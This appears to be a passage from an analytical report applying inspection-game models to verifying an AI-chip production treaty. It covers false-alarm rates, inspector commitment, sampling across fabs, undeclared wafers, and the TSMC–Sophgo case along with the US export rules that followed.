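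Complying is no longer worth zero to the operator, because it carries an average loss of fα. The payoff from cheating is (b + d)β − b, as before. Complying is therefore the better choice when −fα is greater than (b + d)β − b, or

β < (b − fα)/(b + d)

Avenhaus gives this condition for arms control inspections in general. In terms of the detection probability, it is

detection probability > (d + fα)/(b + d)

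False alarms raise the deterrence threshold because they make honesty less attractive, but the effect is usually small. If the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, the threshold is 50 percent without false alarms. It rises to 51 percent if one in ten inspections of an honest operator produces a false alarm and each false alarm does a fifth as much harm to the operator as being caught. If the inspectors could never clear an honest operator, a false alarm would do as much harm as a real detection and the threshold would be 55 percent.

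False alarms have a more serious effect on the inspector. If each one costs it g, inspecting an honest operator costs gα on average, even if the visit itself is free. Without commitment, this brings back some cheating. When the detection probability is high enough to satisfy the condition above, the operator cheats with probability

gα / (gα + (c − a)(1 − β))

The operator cheats about 0.7 percent of the time if the inspector's losses are 100 and 20, as before, the detection probability is 87 percent, the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, and the inspector loses 5 units per false alarm. Binding the inspector to its plan removes this cheating, just as it did when visits cost money.

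### Honest wafers that look mislabeled

In a working fab, a wafer that doesn't match its declaration may have an innocent explanation, although we have so far treated every mismatch as proof of a violation. The wafer may be one of the experimental ones that engineers run inside ordinary lots. It may have been put in a different lot from the one in the records after rework, in which the fab strips off a faulty pattern and prints it again. A clerk may have entered the wrong product code, or the customer may have revised its design after the fab filed the declaration.

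Suppose that five of the illustrative fab's 10,000 wafers fail to match their declarations for reasons like these. A sample of 200 will include at least one of them about 10 percent of the time. A larger sample finds more violations but also more mistakes. With 448 tests, the chance of a false alarm would be about 20 percent.

The inspectors could reduce false alarms by requiring two mismatches instead of one before raising an alarm. The table compares the two rules for 200 tests and 100 mislabeled wafers, assuming that the operator loses a fifth as much from a false alarm as from being caught. The last column gives the highest ratio of gain to loss at which the inspection still deters cheating.

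| Mismatches needed for an alarm | False-alarm rate | Detection probability | Highest gain/loss deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 87% | 6.5 |
| Two | 0.4% | 60% | 1.5 |

Without false alarms, the highest ratio in the first row would be 6.6, so the honest mistakes barely weaken deterrence, but ignoring single mismatches weakens it a great deal. As with unexpected dies on a wafer, it is better to require advance declarations and follow up every mismatch, while making the investigation as easy as possible for an honest operator.

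Inspectors have to do more than accept a plausible story, however, because a violator would also say that its accelerator wafers were an experiment or that someone had entered the wrong code. If the inspectors believed such an excuse half the time and dropped the matter, the detection probability in the illustrative fab would fall from 87 percent to about 43 percent. They could test the excuse by examining the rest of the lot. A clerical error on one wafer should leave its neighbors as declared, while a violator that had filled four lots would have 24 more accelerator wafers in the same carrier. If an operator had spread its wafers over 100 lots, its excuse would be harder to disprove.

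### Choosing the false-alarm rate

When a test depends on an uncertain measurement, the inspector can choose how large a discrepancy will trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms. Reported yield is the clearest case in a fab. In the earlier example, the inspectors' forecast of working accelerators had a standard error of 700 dies a month, or about 2,425 over a year, and the operator hid 4,200 dies.

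The inspector wants the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters. As it lowers the trigger, α rises and β falls, until the operator is indifferent between complying and cheating. Avenhaus and Okada write the condition for this point as

−b + (b + d)β(α) + fα = 0

where β(α) is the chance of a miss at the chosen false-alarm rate. If a false alarm again costs the operator a fifth as much as being caught, the solutions for the illustrative fab are:

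| Gain divided by loss | Shortfall that triggers an alarm | False-alarm rate | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,170 dies | 4% | 50% |
| 2 | 3,110 dies | 10% | 67% |
| 9 | 1,000 dies | 34% | 91% |

To deter the operator in the last row, the inspectors would have to accuse an honest fab about one year in three. Few governments would accept that, and the inspectors might soon stop taking their own alarms seriously. Better forecasts would help far more than a lower trigger. Halving the standard error of each monthly forecast, from 700 dies to 350, would let the inspectors deter the same operator with a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent.

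At the chosen false-alarm rate, the operator gains as much from complying as from cheating, so it has no positive reason to comply. Avenhaus shows that compliance is still an equilibrium, a result he finds surprising. The operator would cheat if the rate were any lower, while a higher rate would keep it compliant but cause more false alarms than necessary. So as long as the operator complies at the chosen rate, the inspector can't do better by changing the rate, and the operator can't gain by cheating.

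An equilibrium exists only if the operator complies when it is indifferent between complying and cheating. If it cheated instead, the inspector would announce a slightly higher rate, at which the operator strictly prefers to comply. But whatever rate the inspector chose, a slightly lower one would also deter cheating and cause fewer false alarms, so it would have no best choice. Von Stengel credits this argument to a 1991 paper by Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir. In practice nobody knows the payoffs precisely enough to find the exact point of indifference, and a sensible inspector would accept a few more false alarms for a margin of safety.

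Avenhaus and Okada also rule out equilibria that depend on empty threats. An operator might threaten to cheat unless the inspector adopts a more lenient test, and an inspector that believed the threat might give in. But once the inspector has committed to the stricter test, cheating would only hurt the operator, so the inspector should ignore the threat.

In this simple game, some false-alarm rate always deters cheating, provided that a false alarm hurts the operator less than being caught. Avenhaus and Krieger show that this can fail when a violator profits until the inspectors find it, because even a test that never misses can't take back what the violator has already gained. For some payoffs, only a middle range of false-alarm rates deters cheating. At lower rates the test misses too many violations, and at higher rates honest operators suffer so many false alarms that they would do no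 worse by cheating. If the gain is larger still, no rate deters cheating, and either inspectors need to come more often or governments need to increase the penalty.

### Whether inspectors would keep to the plan

The analysis so far depends on the operator believing that the inspector will carry out the announced plan. A treaty that fixes the number of tests and funds them in advance makes this easier to believe. But governments may still cut the budget after several years without incident, and inspectors may see little point in opening the last 50 carriers.

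The further a plan's detection probability is above the level needed for deterrence, the more inspections the inspectors can skip. If the illustrative fab's operator expects them to carry out only a share of the planned inspections, the detection probability it faces is 87 percent multiplied by that share. When the operator's gain equals its loss, the inspectors can skip up to 42 percent of inspections at random and still deter it. When its gain is six times its loss, deterrence requires a detection probability of 86 percent, so they can skip hardly any.

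Rewarding inspectors for catching violators makes the problem worse. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyzes an authority that pays an agent according to the number of offenses the agent detects. If several levels of monitoring lead to the same number of detections, the agent will choose the lowest. The authority therefore cannot implement many monitoring policies, especially intensive ones, even with unlimited money for rewards. In a fab, an inspector would detect no violations if it tested nothing or if it tested enough wafers to deter them all. An inspector paid for detections might even test slightly too few wafers to deter the operator, so that there would be violations to detect.

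Governments should therefore judge an inspectorate by whether it carries out its announced plan. A public draw makes this possible by producing a list of wafers that the inspectors were supposed to test. Someone other than the operator has to check that those wafers were tested, because a cheating operator will not complain about a missed test and an honest one may be glad of the time saved.

Political pressure can also weaken a commitment. A powerful state might persuade the inspectorate to postpone a visit, or its rivals might press for extra ones. An inspectorate that has to follow a random draw has a good reason to refuse both. This protection disappears if the director can cancel visits without explaining why.

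An inspector can't calculate a sufficient plan without knowing the operator's payoffs. *Inspector Leadership with Incomplete Information* (Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir, 1991) addresses this problem. Suppose the operator's gain from cheating undetected is probably equal to its loss from being caught, but might be nine times as large. In the illustrative fab, 69 tests deter the first kind of operator and 227 deter both. With only 69 tests, the second kind will cheat, and the inspectors will catch it about half the time. If the inspector again loses 100 units from an undetected violation and 20 from a detected one, it loses 60 on average. If 200 tests cost 1 unit, the extra 158 cost about 0.8, so they are worthwhile if the chance of facing the second kind is above about 1.3 percent. These figures are invented, but when tests cost little compared with the loss from an undetected violation, the inspector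 should plan for operators that it considers quite unlikely.

### Dividing tests among several fabs

An inspectorate responsible for several fabs has to announce how it will divide its effort among them. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) models an inspector with a fixed budget and two independent parties, either of which might cheat. If each additional unit of effort raises the detection probability by less than the one before, the inspector should divide its effort between the two parties in fixed shares. If each additional unit raises it by more, the inspector should put all its effort into one party chosen at random.

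Random sampling of wafers has diminishing returns, because later tests matter only if the earlier ones have found nothing. Suppose an inspectorate has 200 tests for two fabs like the illustrative one. If it runs 100 in each, both operators face a detection probability of about 64 percent. If it tosses a coin to choose one fab and runs all 200 there, each operator faces half of 87 percent, or about 43 percent. When the operators' gains from cheating equal their losses from being caught, only dividing the tests deters them.

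The fixed effort of each visit can reverse this. Suppose traveling to a fab, passing through security and sealing the carriers takes as much effort as 150 tests. With a total budget equivalent to 350 tests, visiting both fabs leaves only 25 tests for each and a detection probability of 22 percent. Visiting one fab, chosen at random, leaves 200 tests, and each operator faces a 43 percent chance of detection. A rule that ignores single mismatches also produces increasing returns when samples are small. In the illustrative fab, doubling the sample from 20 wafers to 40 would raise the chance of finding at least two mislabeled wafers from 1.7 percent to about 6 percent.

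Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can waste a lot of it. The most likely fixed rule is equal treatment. If one operator's gain from cheating equals its loss if caught, and another's gain is nine times its loss, 69 tests in the first fab and 227 in the second deter both. Dividing the same 296 tests equally would give each operator a detection probability of about 78 percent, more than is needed to deter the first but too little to deter the second. The efficient division requires the inspectorate to say publicly that it considers one state more tempted than another. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) looks for a more objective basis for such decisions, using a game with several states and the conditions for deterring each of them.

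Sengupta and Hassan instead sought to maximize the expected number of countries in which chemical inspectors detect at least one violation. By this measure, the formula adopted in 2008 was better than its two predecessors but not optimal. Their optimal formula gives countries with more plants a higher chance of selection, but only up to 340 plants, where the limit of 20 inspections takes effect. They assumed that an inspection is equally likely to find a violation everywhere. To deter violations rather than just detect them, an inspectorate would also have to consider what each country stood to gain from cheating.

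An uneven division of tests can also deter more operators when the budget is too small to deter them all. Suppose three fabs like the illustrative one need 69, 69 and 227 tests to deter their operators, and the inspectorate can make only 200. Dividing these almost equally would give each fab 66 or 67 tests and deter nobody. Giving 69 to each of the first two would deter both operators and leave 62 for the third, whose operator would cheat and probably get away with it. Announcing this plan would let the third operator know that it faced only 62 tests, but keeping the plan secret would give up the commitment that deters the other two.

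## How well the model fits a real fab and a real state

The 87 percent detection probability in the illustrative fab holds only if all 100 accelerator wafers are on the list the inspectors sample from and a test reveals what is wrong with them. It deters the operator only if the operator weighs gain against loss roughly as the model supposes. Each of these assumptions can fail in ways that testing more wafers won't fix.

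### Wafers that are not on the list

Suppose the illustrative fab makes 10,100 wafers, 100 of them filled with accelerators, and the operator leaves those 100 out of its declaration. Inspectors would find nothing wrong even if they tested all 10,000 declared wafers. If the operator leaves out 50 accelerator wafers and mislabels the other 50, the detection probability is 64 percent. If it leaves out 90 and mislabels 10, the probability is 18 percent.

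Removing a wafer after declaring it is riskier than never listing it, because the operator may have to account for a declared wafer. As long as the operator files the list before the draw, a missing wafer is as likely as any other to be in the sample, and the operator will have nothing to show inspectors. If the fab had to keep broken and finished wafers until inspectors released them, the operator couldn't claim that the missing wafer had broken or gone to a customer.

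Inspectors can look for undeclared wafers by estimating the fab's output themselves and comparing the result with the declaration. The estimate has to be very good, because 100 extra wafers are only 1 percent of the output. The table assumes that inspectors raise an alarm when their estimate exceeds the declaration by a set margin, which they choose so that an honest fab has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm:

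| Standard error of the estimate | Chance of detecting 100 undeclared wafers |
|---|---|
| 200 wafers | 13% |
| 100 wafers | 26% |
| 50 wafers | 64% |
| 25 wafers | 99% |

Leaving wafers off the list becomes as risky as mislabeling them only when the standard error falls to about 36 wafers in 10,000. Wasil and colleagues suggest bounding a plant's output by its floor area or its number of lithography machines, but this would be far too imprecise, since the same machines can easily produce several percent more in one month than in another.

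An operator will either mislabel wafers or leave them undeclared, whichever is less risky. If the inspectors' estimate of the number of wafers has a standard error of 50, about 100 tests are enough to make mislabeling as risky as not declaring. The other 100 tests in the plan then do little to deter an operator that could leave its accelerators undeclared, and the inspectors would do better to put that effort into counting wafers.

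### Independent counts and forged records

A fab buys its wafers as blank discs. A few companies make most of the world's blanks, so inspectors could ask them how many they had delivered. But fabs also use blank wafers to check their machines and to fill empty places in a batch. If the illustrative fab used 2,000 of these a month, the operator could hide 100 accelerator wafers by overstating that number by 5 percent. The inspectors would need to include test and filler wafers on the list and sample them too.

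The lithography machines log each wafer's passes. With 25 layers, 10,000 wafers make 250,000 passes, and 100 undeclared wafers add 2,500 more. If 2 percent of passes were rework, the operator could explain the extra ones by reporting 3 percent. An inspector might find that rate a little high but couldn't treat it as proof of cheating.

Checking masks can catch small-scale cheating that testing wafers would probably miss. An operator needs a full set of accelerator masks to make even one wafer, so the chance of finding a mask doesn't depend on how many wafers the operator makes. Suppose the fab stores 5,000 masks, 25 of them for the undeclared accelerator. Inspectors who examine 200 masks at random have a 64 percent chance of picking at least one of the 25. Testing 200 wafers gives them only a 2 percent chance of finding a single mislabeled wafer.

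But masks are small and easy to carry, so an operator with any warning would take them out of the building. Inspectors would have to arrive without notice or control the mask store. The check also fails in a fab permitted to make some accelerators, because the masks are supposed to be there.

A state that controls the fab can falsify all the records on the fab's computers. It may also be able to pressure domestic suppliers and its own customs office. The same people would probably alter all these records, and if they were careful, the records would agree perfectly. So if three records each had a 50 percent chance of exposing the undeclared wafers, their combined chance would probably be lower than the 87.5 percent it would be if the operator's mistakes in each were independent.

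The most useful counts are therefore those that the operator can't edit. Foreign suppliers could report deliveries of blank wafers directly to the inspectorate. Inspectors could also fit a sealed counter to each lithography machine, much as the IAEA uses seals and cameras in nuclear plants. The counter would need to record only how many wafers went through, so customers would not have to reveal their designs. The operator could still try to tamper with the counter, but doing so without breaking the seal is harder than changing a number in a database.

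### Numbers burned into each die

A manufacturer can give each die its own number by burning a pattern of tiny fuses during electrical testing. If a treaty required such numbers and a register of them, an undeclared die would have no number, an invented number, or a number copied from a declared die. The inspectorate could prevent invented numbers by issuing every valid number with a cryptographic signature. The operator could still copy numbers, but two dies with the same number would prove that something was wrong.

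Finding such a pair requires access to both dies. Suppose 100 accelerator wafers yield 4,200 undeclared working dies, and the operator copies a declared die's number onto each. If inspectors read a random 1 percent of the declared dies and a random 1 percent of the undeclared ones, they have a 34 percent chance of seeing at least one number twice. If they read 10 percent of each, they are almost certain to see one. But the undeclared dies would probably be in a data center that inspectors didn't know about, so they couldn't read any of them.

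The numbers stored in a chip's fuses are more useful after an undeclared chip has turned up, because investigators can trace a genuine number to a lot and an order. A cheating operator could leave the fuses blank, but it couldn't erase the circuit layout, which investigators relied on in the largest known case of misdirected AI chips from a leading fab.

### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, which many regarded as the most advanced AI processor in mass production by a Chinese company, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use machines that contain US technology, so export rules prohibit them from making chips for Huawei, which is on a US trade list. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

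According to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, a Reuters story from April 2025, the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies to this design in recent years and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. At the illustrative fab's 42 working dies per wafer, three million dies would take about 71,000 wafers, which is seven months of the fab's entire output and more than 700 times the goal quantity.

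*TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’* (Lim, 2024) covered the first reports that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made AI or smartphone chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the teardown. In November 2024 the department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of the 7-nanometer generation or newer that could be used for AI. Sophgo had denied in October doing any business with Huawei, but in January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei.

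Checking wafers against their paperwork would not have exposed any of this, even if inspectors had tested every wafer. As far as anyone has reported, the wafers carried exactly the design that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC had recorded the order as Sophgo's. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes the chips as obtained "by deception", and the deception was about who they were for.

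An inspector looking for accelerators, and not just for wafers that differed from their records, might have become suspicious. Heim argues that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, given the risk that the chips would go to Huawei. The layout could have shown an inspector that the chip was an accelerator, but not where it would go. Under a treaty that allowed accelerators for declared data centers, inspectors would have to follow the dies through packaging and installation, as the MIRI draft proposes, to learn that they were going somewhere else.

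Inspectors could also audit customers. Suppose a fab has 50 customers for its advanced chips and one is a front for somebody else. The whole violation is in one item, so r in the sample-size formula is 1, and the chance of finding it equals the share of customers audited. A 90 percent chance requires 45 audits. If the violator used five fronts, auditing 25 customers would find at least one of them more than 97 percent of the time. One large false order is therefore much safer for the violator than several small ones, provided its size doesn't attract attention.

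The teardown worked because all the dies were alike. TechInsights needed only one of nearly three million to show that TSMC's dies were reaching Huawei, whereas inspectors in the fab could have examined thousands without learning this. But by then TSMC had been making the dies for some time, and Huawei already had its processors. Buying and opening finished products is a cheap way to catch large deceptions, but it catches them late. It wouldn't work for chips that a government kept in its own data centers and never sold.

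In the inspection game the operator cheats, but this case has an extra player, a customer that appears to have deceived the operator, which may or may not have been careless. Claims Journal reports that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. If the penalty were set at the legal maximum of twice the sales, $1 billion would correspond to $500 million in sales, or about $170 for each of three million dies. Such a penalty would not directly deter Huawei or Sophgo, but it would give fabs a strong reason to investigate their customers. The department had taken no public action against TSMC by April 2025, and no outcome seems to have become public since.

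### What a fab may assume about a customer's design

The US government has responded by changing what fabs may assume about the chips they make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the bureau's earlier guidance had not worked. The bureau had told fabs to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the legal performance limits. A customer could order a die just below the threshold and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product. The fab's contract might forbid it to analyze the design file, and even if allowed to, the fab might struggle to work out the chip's performance.

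These problems would affect treaty inspectors too. The large dies in today's leading accelerators are easy to recognize, but a violator could design smaller, less unusual-looking dies and join several during packaging. The identification probability would then depend on how the treaty defined an accelerator and on whether inspectors could follow the dies to the packaging plant.

The bureau relied on facts that somebody other than the customer can check. A fab knows which generation of manufacturing technology it is using, and the packaging company can confirm the number of transistors in the finished product. From January 2025, fabs and packaging companies had to presume that any advanced logic chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise. They could do this if the designer was one of 33 approved companies, or if an approved packaging company vouched for the transistor count. They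 could also do it if the designer was "authorized", which meant that it came from Taiwan or certain other countries and had agreed to provide information about itself. The fab had to send this information to the government every quarter, along with the products and quantities it had sold. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave these designers until the end of 2026 to apply for full approval.

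The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Most of it concerns data centers and chip exports, but it also changes the presumption for fabs. Its amendments "reduce the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in places where advanced AI chips already require a license. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and whether it applies depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

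The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), also a Reuters story, describes the immediate effect on TSMC. The company could previously check the computing power and other characteristics of some Chinese designs to see whether they fell outside the controls, but it can no longer clear the affected customers that way. According to two people familiar with the matter, TSMC halted those customers' orders for chips of the 16-nanometer generation or newer unless they obtained a US license. It generally limited them to 28- and 40-nanometer technology, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

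Under this rule, an order like Sophgo's would normally need a license whatever the design file contained. The US government has in effect stopped trying to identify each restricted chip and accepted more false alarms. Some of the Chinese designs that TSMC can no longer make without a license are presumably harmless, and the rule burdens their designers too. This may be a sensible tradeoff for a government that cares much more about missed violations than about lost sales.

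The rule gives violators a reason to lie about ownership instead of performance. According to The Straits Times, TSMC's guidance now calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. The bureau had already written in 2025 that Chinese and other entities were persistently using intermediaries and shell companies to evade its controls.

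A chip treaty could adopt a similar presumption and count every advanced wafer as an accelerator wafer until the customer had passed a check. The United States can impose such a presumption alone because the fabs depend on its technology. Treaty members would have to agree on one, and few would accept a rule that treated their companies as suspects based on where they were headquartered. The American rule also relies on the fab to enforce it, which makes sense when a customer is deceiving the fab but not when both work for the same government.

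### What nuclear inspectors have caught and missed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well inspections have worked. Nuclear safeguards have a strong record at declared sites, but inspectors have failed to detect undeclared ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactors while Iraq worked on enriching uranium in buildings it had not declared. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

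Part of the reason was legal. Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on checking the material states had declared. In 1997 it adopted a model protocol under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. Inspectors who had the right to test declared wafers but not to look in the next building would likewise miss undeclared wafers there.

Tests at declared sites can sometimes reveal undeclared activity. In 1992 the IAEA analyzed samples from North Korea's plants and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more times than it had admitted. Plutonium changes composition as it ages, so the samples showed when it had been separated. A fab probably leaves no evidence as informative, apart from logs that the operator can alter.

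It is harder to tell how much deterrence contributed to the good record at declared sites. If inspectors have an 87 percent chance of catching each violation, three violations will all escape about once in 450 times, so a long period without a catch would be good evidence that hardly anyone had cheated. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the IAEA's low level, three violations would all escape about half the time, and the same record would be very weak evidence.

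Even a record that rules out frequent cheating can't show why states complied, because a deterred violation leaves no trace. The chemical inspectors' record has the same limitation. Most countries with nuclear plants have probably never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of whether inspections deter cheating.

Countries that did want nuclear weapons are more informative. Iraq and Libya both tried to enrich uranium in secret, which is what the model predicts when the declared route is risky and the undeclared one is not. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because Iraq and Libya might have preferred secret plants even if nobody had inspected the declared ones. A state that takes material from a declared plant gets only what is there, while a secret enrichment plant can keep producing.

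Iraq also provides evidence on the other side. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors would probably have noticed within months. War interrupted the plan before Iraq had made a bomb, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. Iraq was already under severe sanctions and expected an attack, so being detected would have added little to what it faced. In the model's terms, d had risen and b had fallen, and a detection probability that had been enough to deter Iraq in July was no longer enough in September. Negotiators who fix a sample size for ten years can't adjust it to changes like these.

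The comparison is encouraging for chips in some ways. A hidden fab would be much harder to build than a hidden centrifuge hall, because it would need advanced lithography machines that very few companies can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security also notes that only a small number of fabs can produce the chips it restricts. A violator would therefore be more likely to use a declared fab and conceal the wafers or the customer. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying agreements on AI would be no harder than problems nuclear arms control has already managed. That seems plausible for chip production, but the preparation would have to include much better ways of counting wafers than any inspectorate has now.

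### An operator that miscalculates

Iraq's plan was reckless, but the threshold formula can still explain it. Other violations fit the model less well because the operator is not a single decision-maker. Suppose a government would gain as much from cheating as it would lose if caught, but the official in charge of the secret program would gain nine times as much in money and promotion as he would lose. The government's threshold is 50 percent and the official's is 90 percent. An 87 percent detection probability would deter the government, but the official might go ahead without telling the government everything.

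Operators can also misjudge the chance of detection. An operator that thought inspectors would test 100 wafers instead of 200 would expect a detection probability of 64 percent, which is still enough to deter it if its gain equals its loss. One that expected 200 tests but thought it could explain away half of all detections would put the probability at 43 percent and cheat. The second mistake seems more likely, since people who prepare a cover story tend to believe in it. It is also harder to correct, because an inspectorate can publish its sample size but can't easily show in advance that it will reject a good excuse.

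Some violators break the rules by mistake, without weighing the risk of detection. Applied Materials appears to have misunderstood the export rules, and a fab could break a treaty because a manager misread an annex. Deterrence doesn't prevent these violations, although sampling will still find them.

### Using the model anyway

The model's detection calculations do not assume a rational violator. Under simple random sampling, an operator that chooses lots carelessly faces the same risk of detection as one that chooses them strategically. Where placement matters, inspectors plan against the operator's best strategy, so a confused operator will be easier to catch. If the test always recognizes a mislabeled wafer, 87 percent is a fairly dependable estimate of the detection probability for the cases it covers.

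The deterrence half is much less dependable, but it can show where an inspectorate is wasting effort. An operator that wants undeclared accelerators has several routes, and each of the weaknesses above can be treated as another one. Suppose the inspectors in the illustrative fab test 200 wafers, estimate its output with a standard error of 50 wafers, and audit half of its customers:

| How the operator gets 100 wafers of accelerators | Detection probability |
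|---|---|
| Mislabels them | 87% |
| Leaves them off the list | 64% |
| Makes them openly for a false customer | 50% |

If the routes cost about the same, the operator will use a false customer. Doubling the number of wafer tests to 400 would therefore raise the first figure to 98 percent without deterring any more operators. Auditing the remaining customers would raise the lowest figure to 64 percent, enough to deter an operator whose gain is up to about 1.8 times its loss. This assumes that an audit always exposes a false customer, which is optimistic, since a well-prepared front company would have plausible owners, a real office and perhaps a few products of its own.
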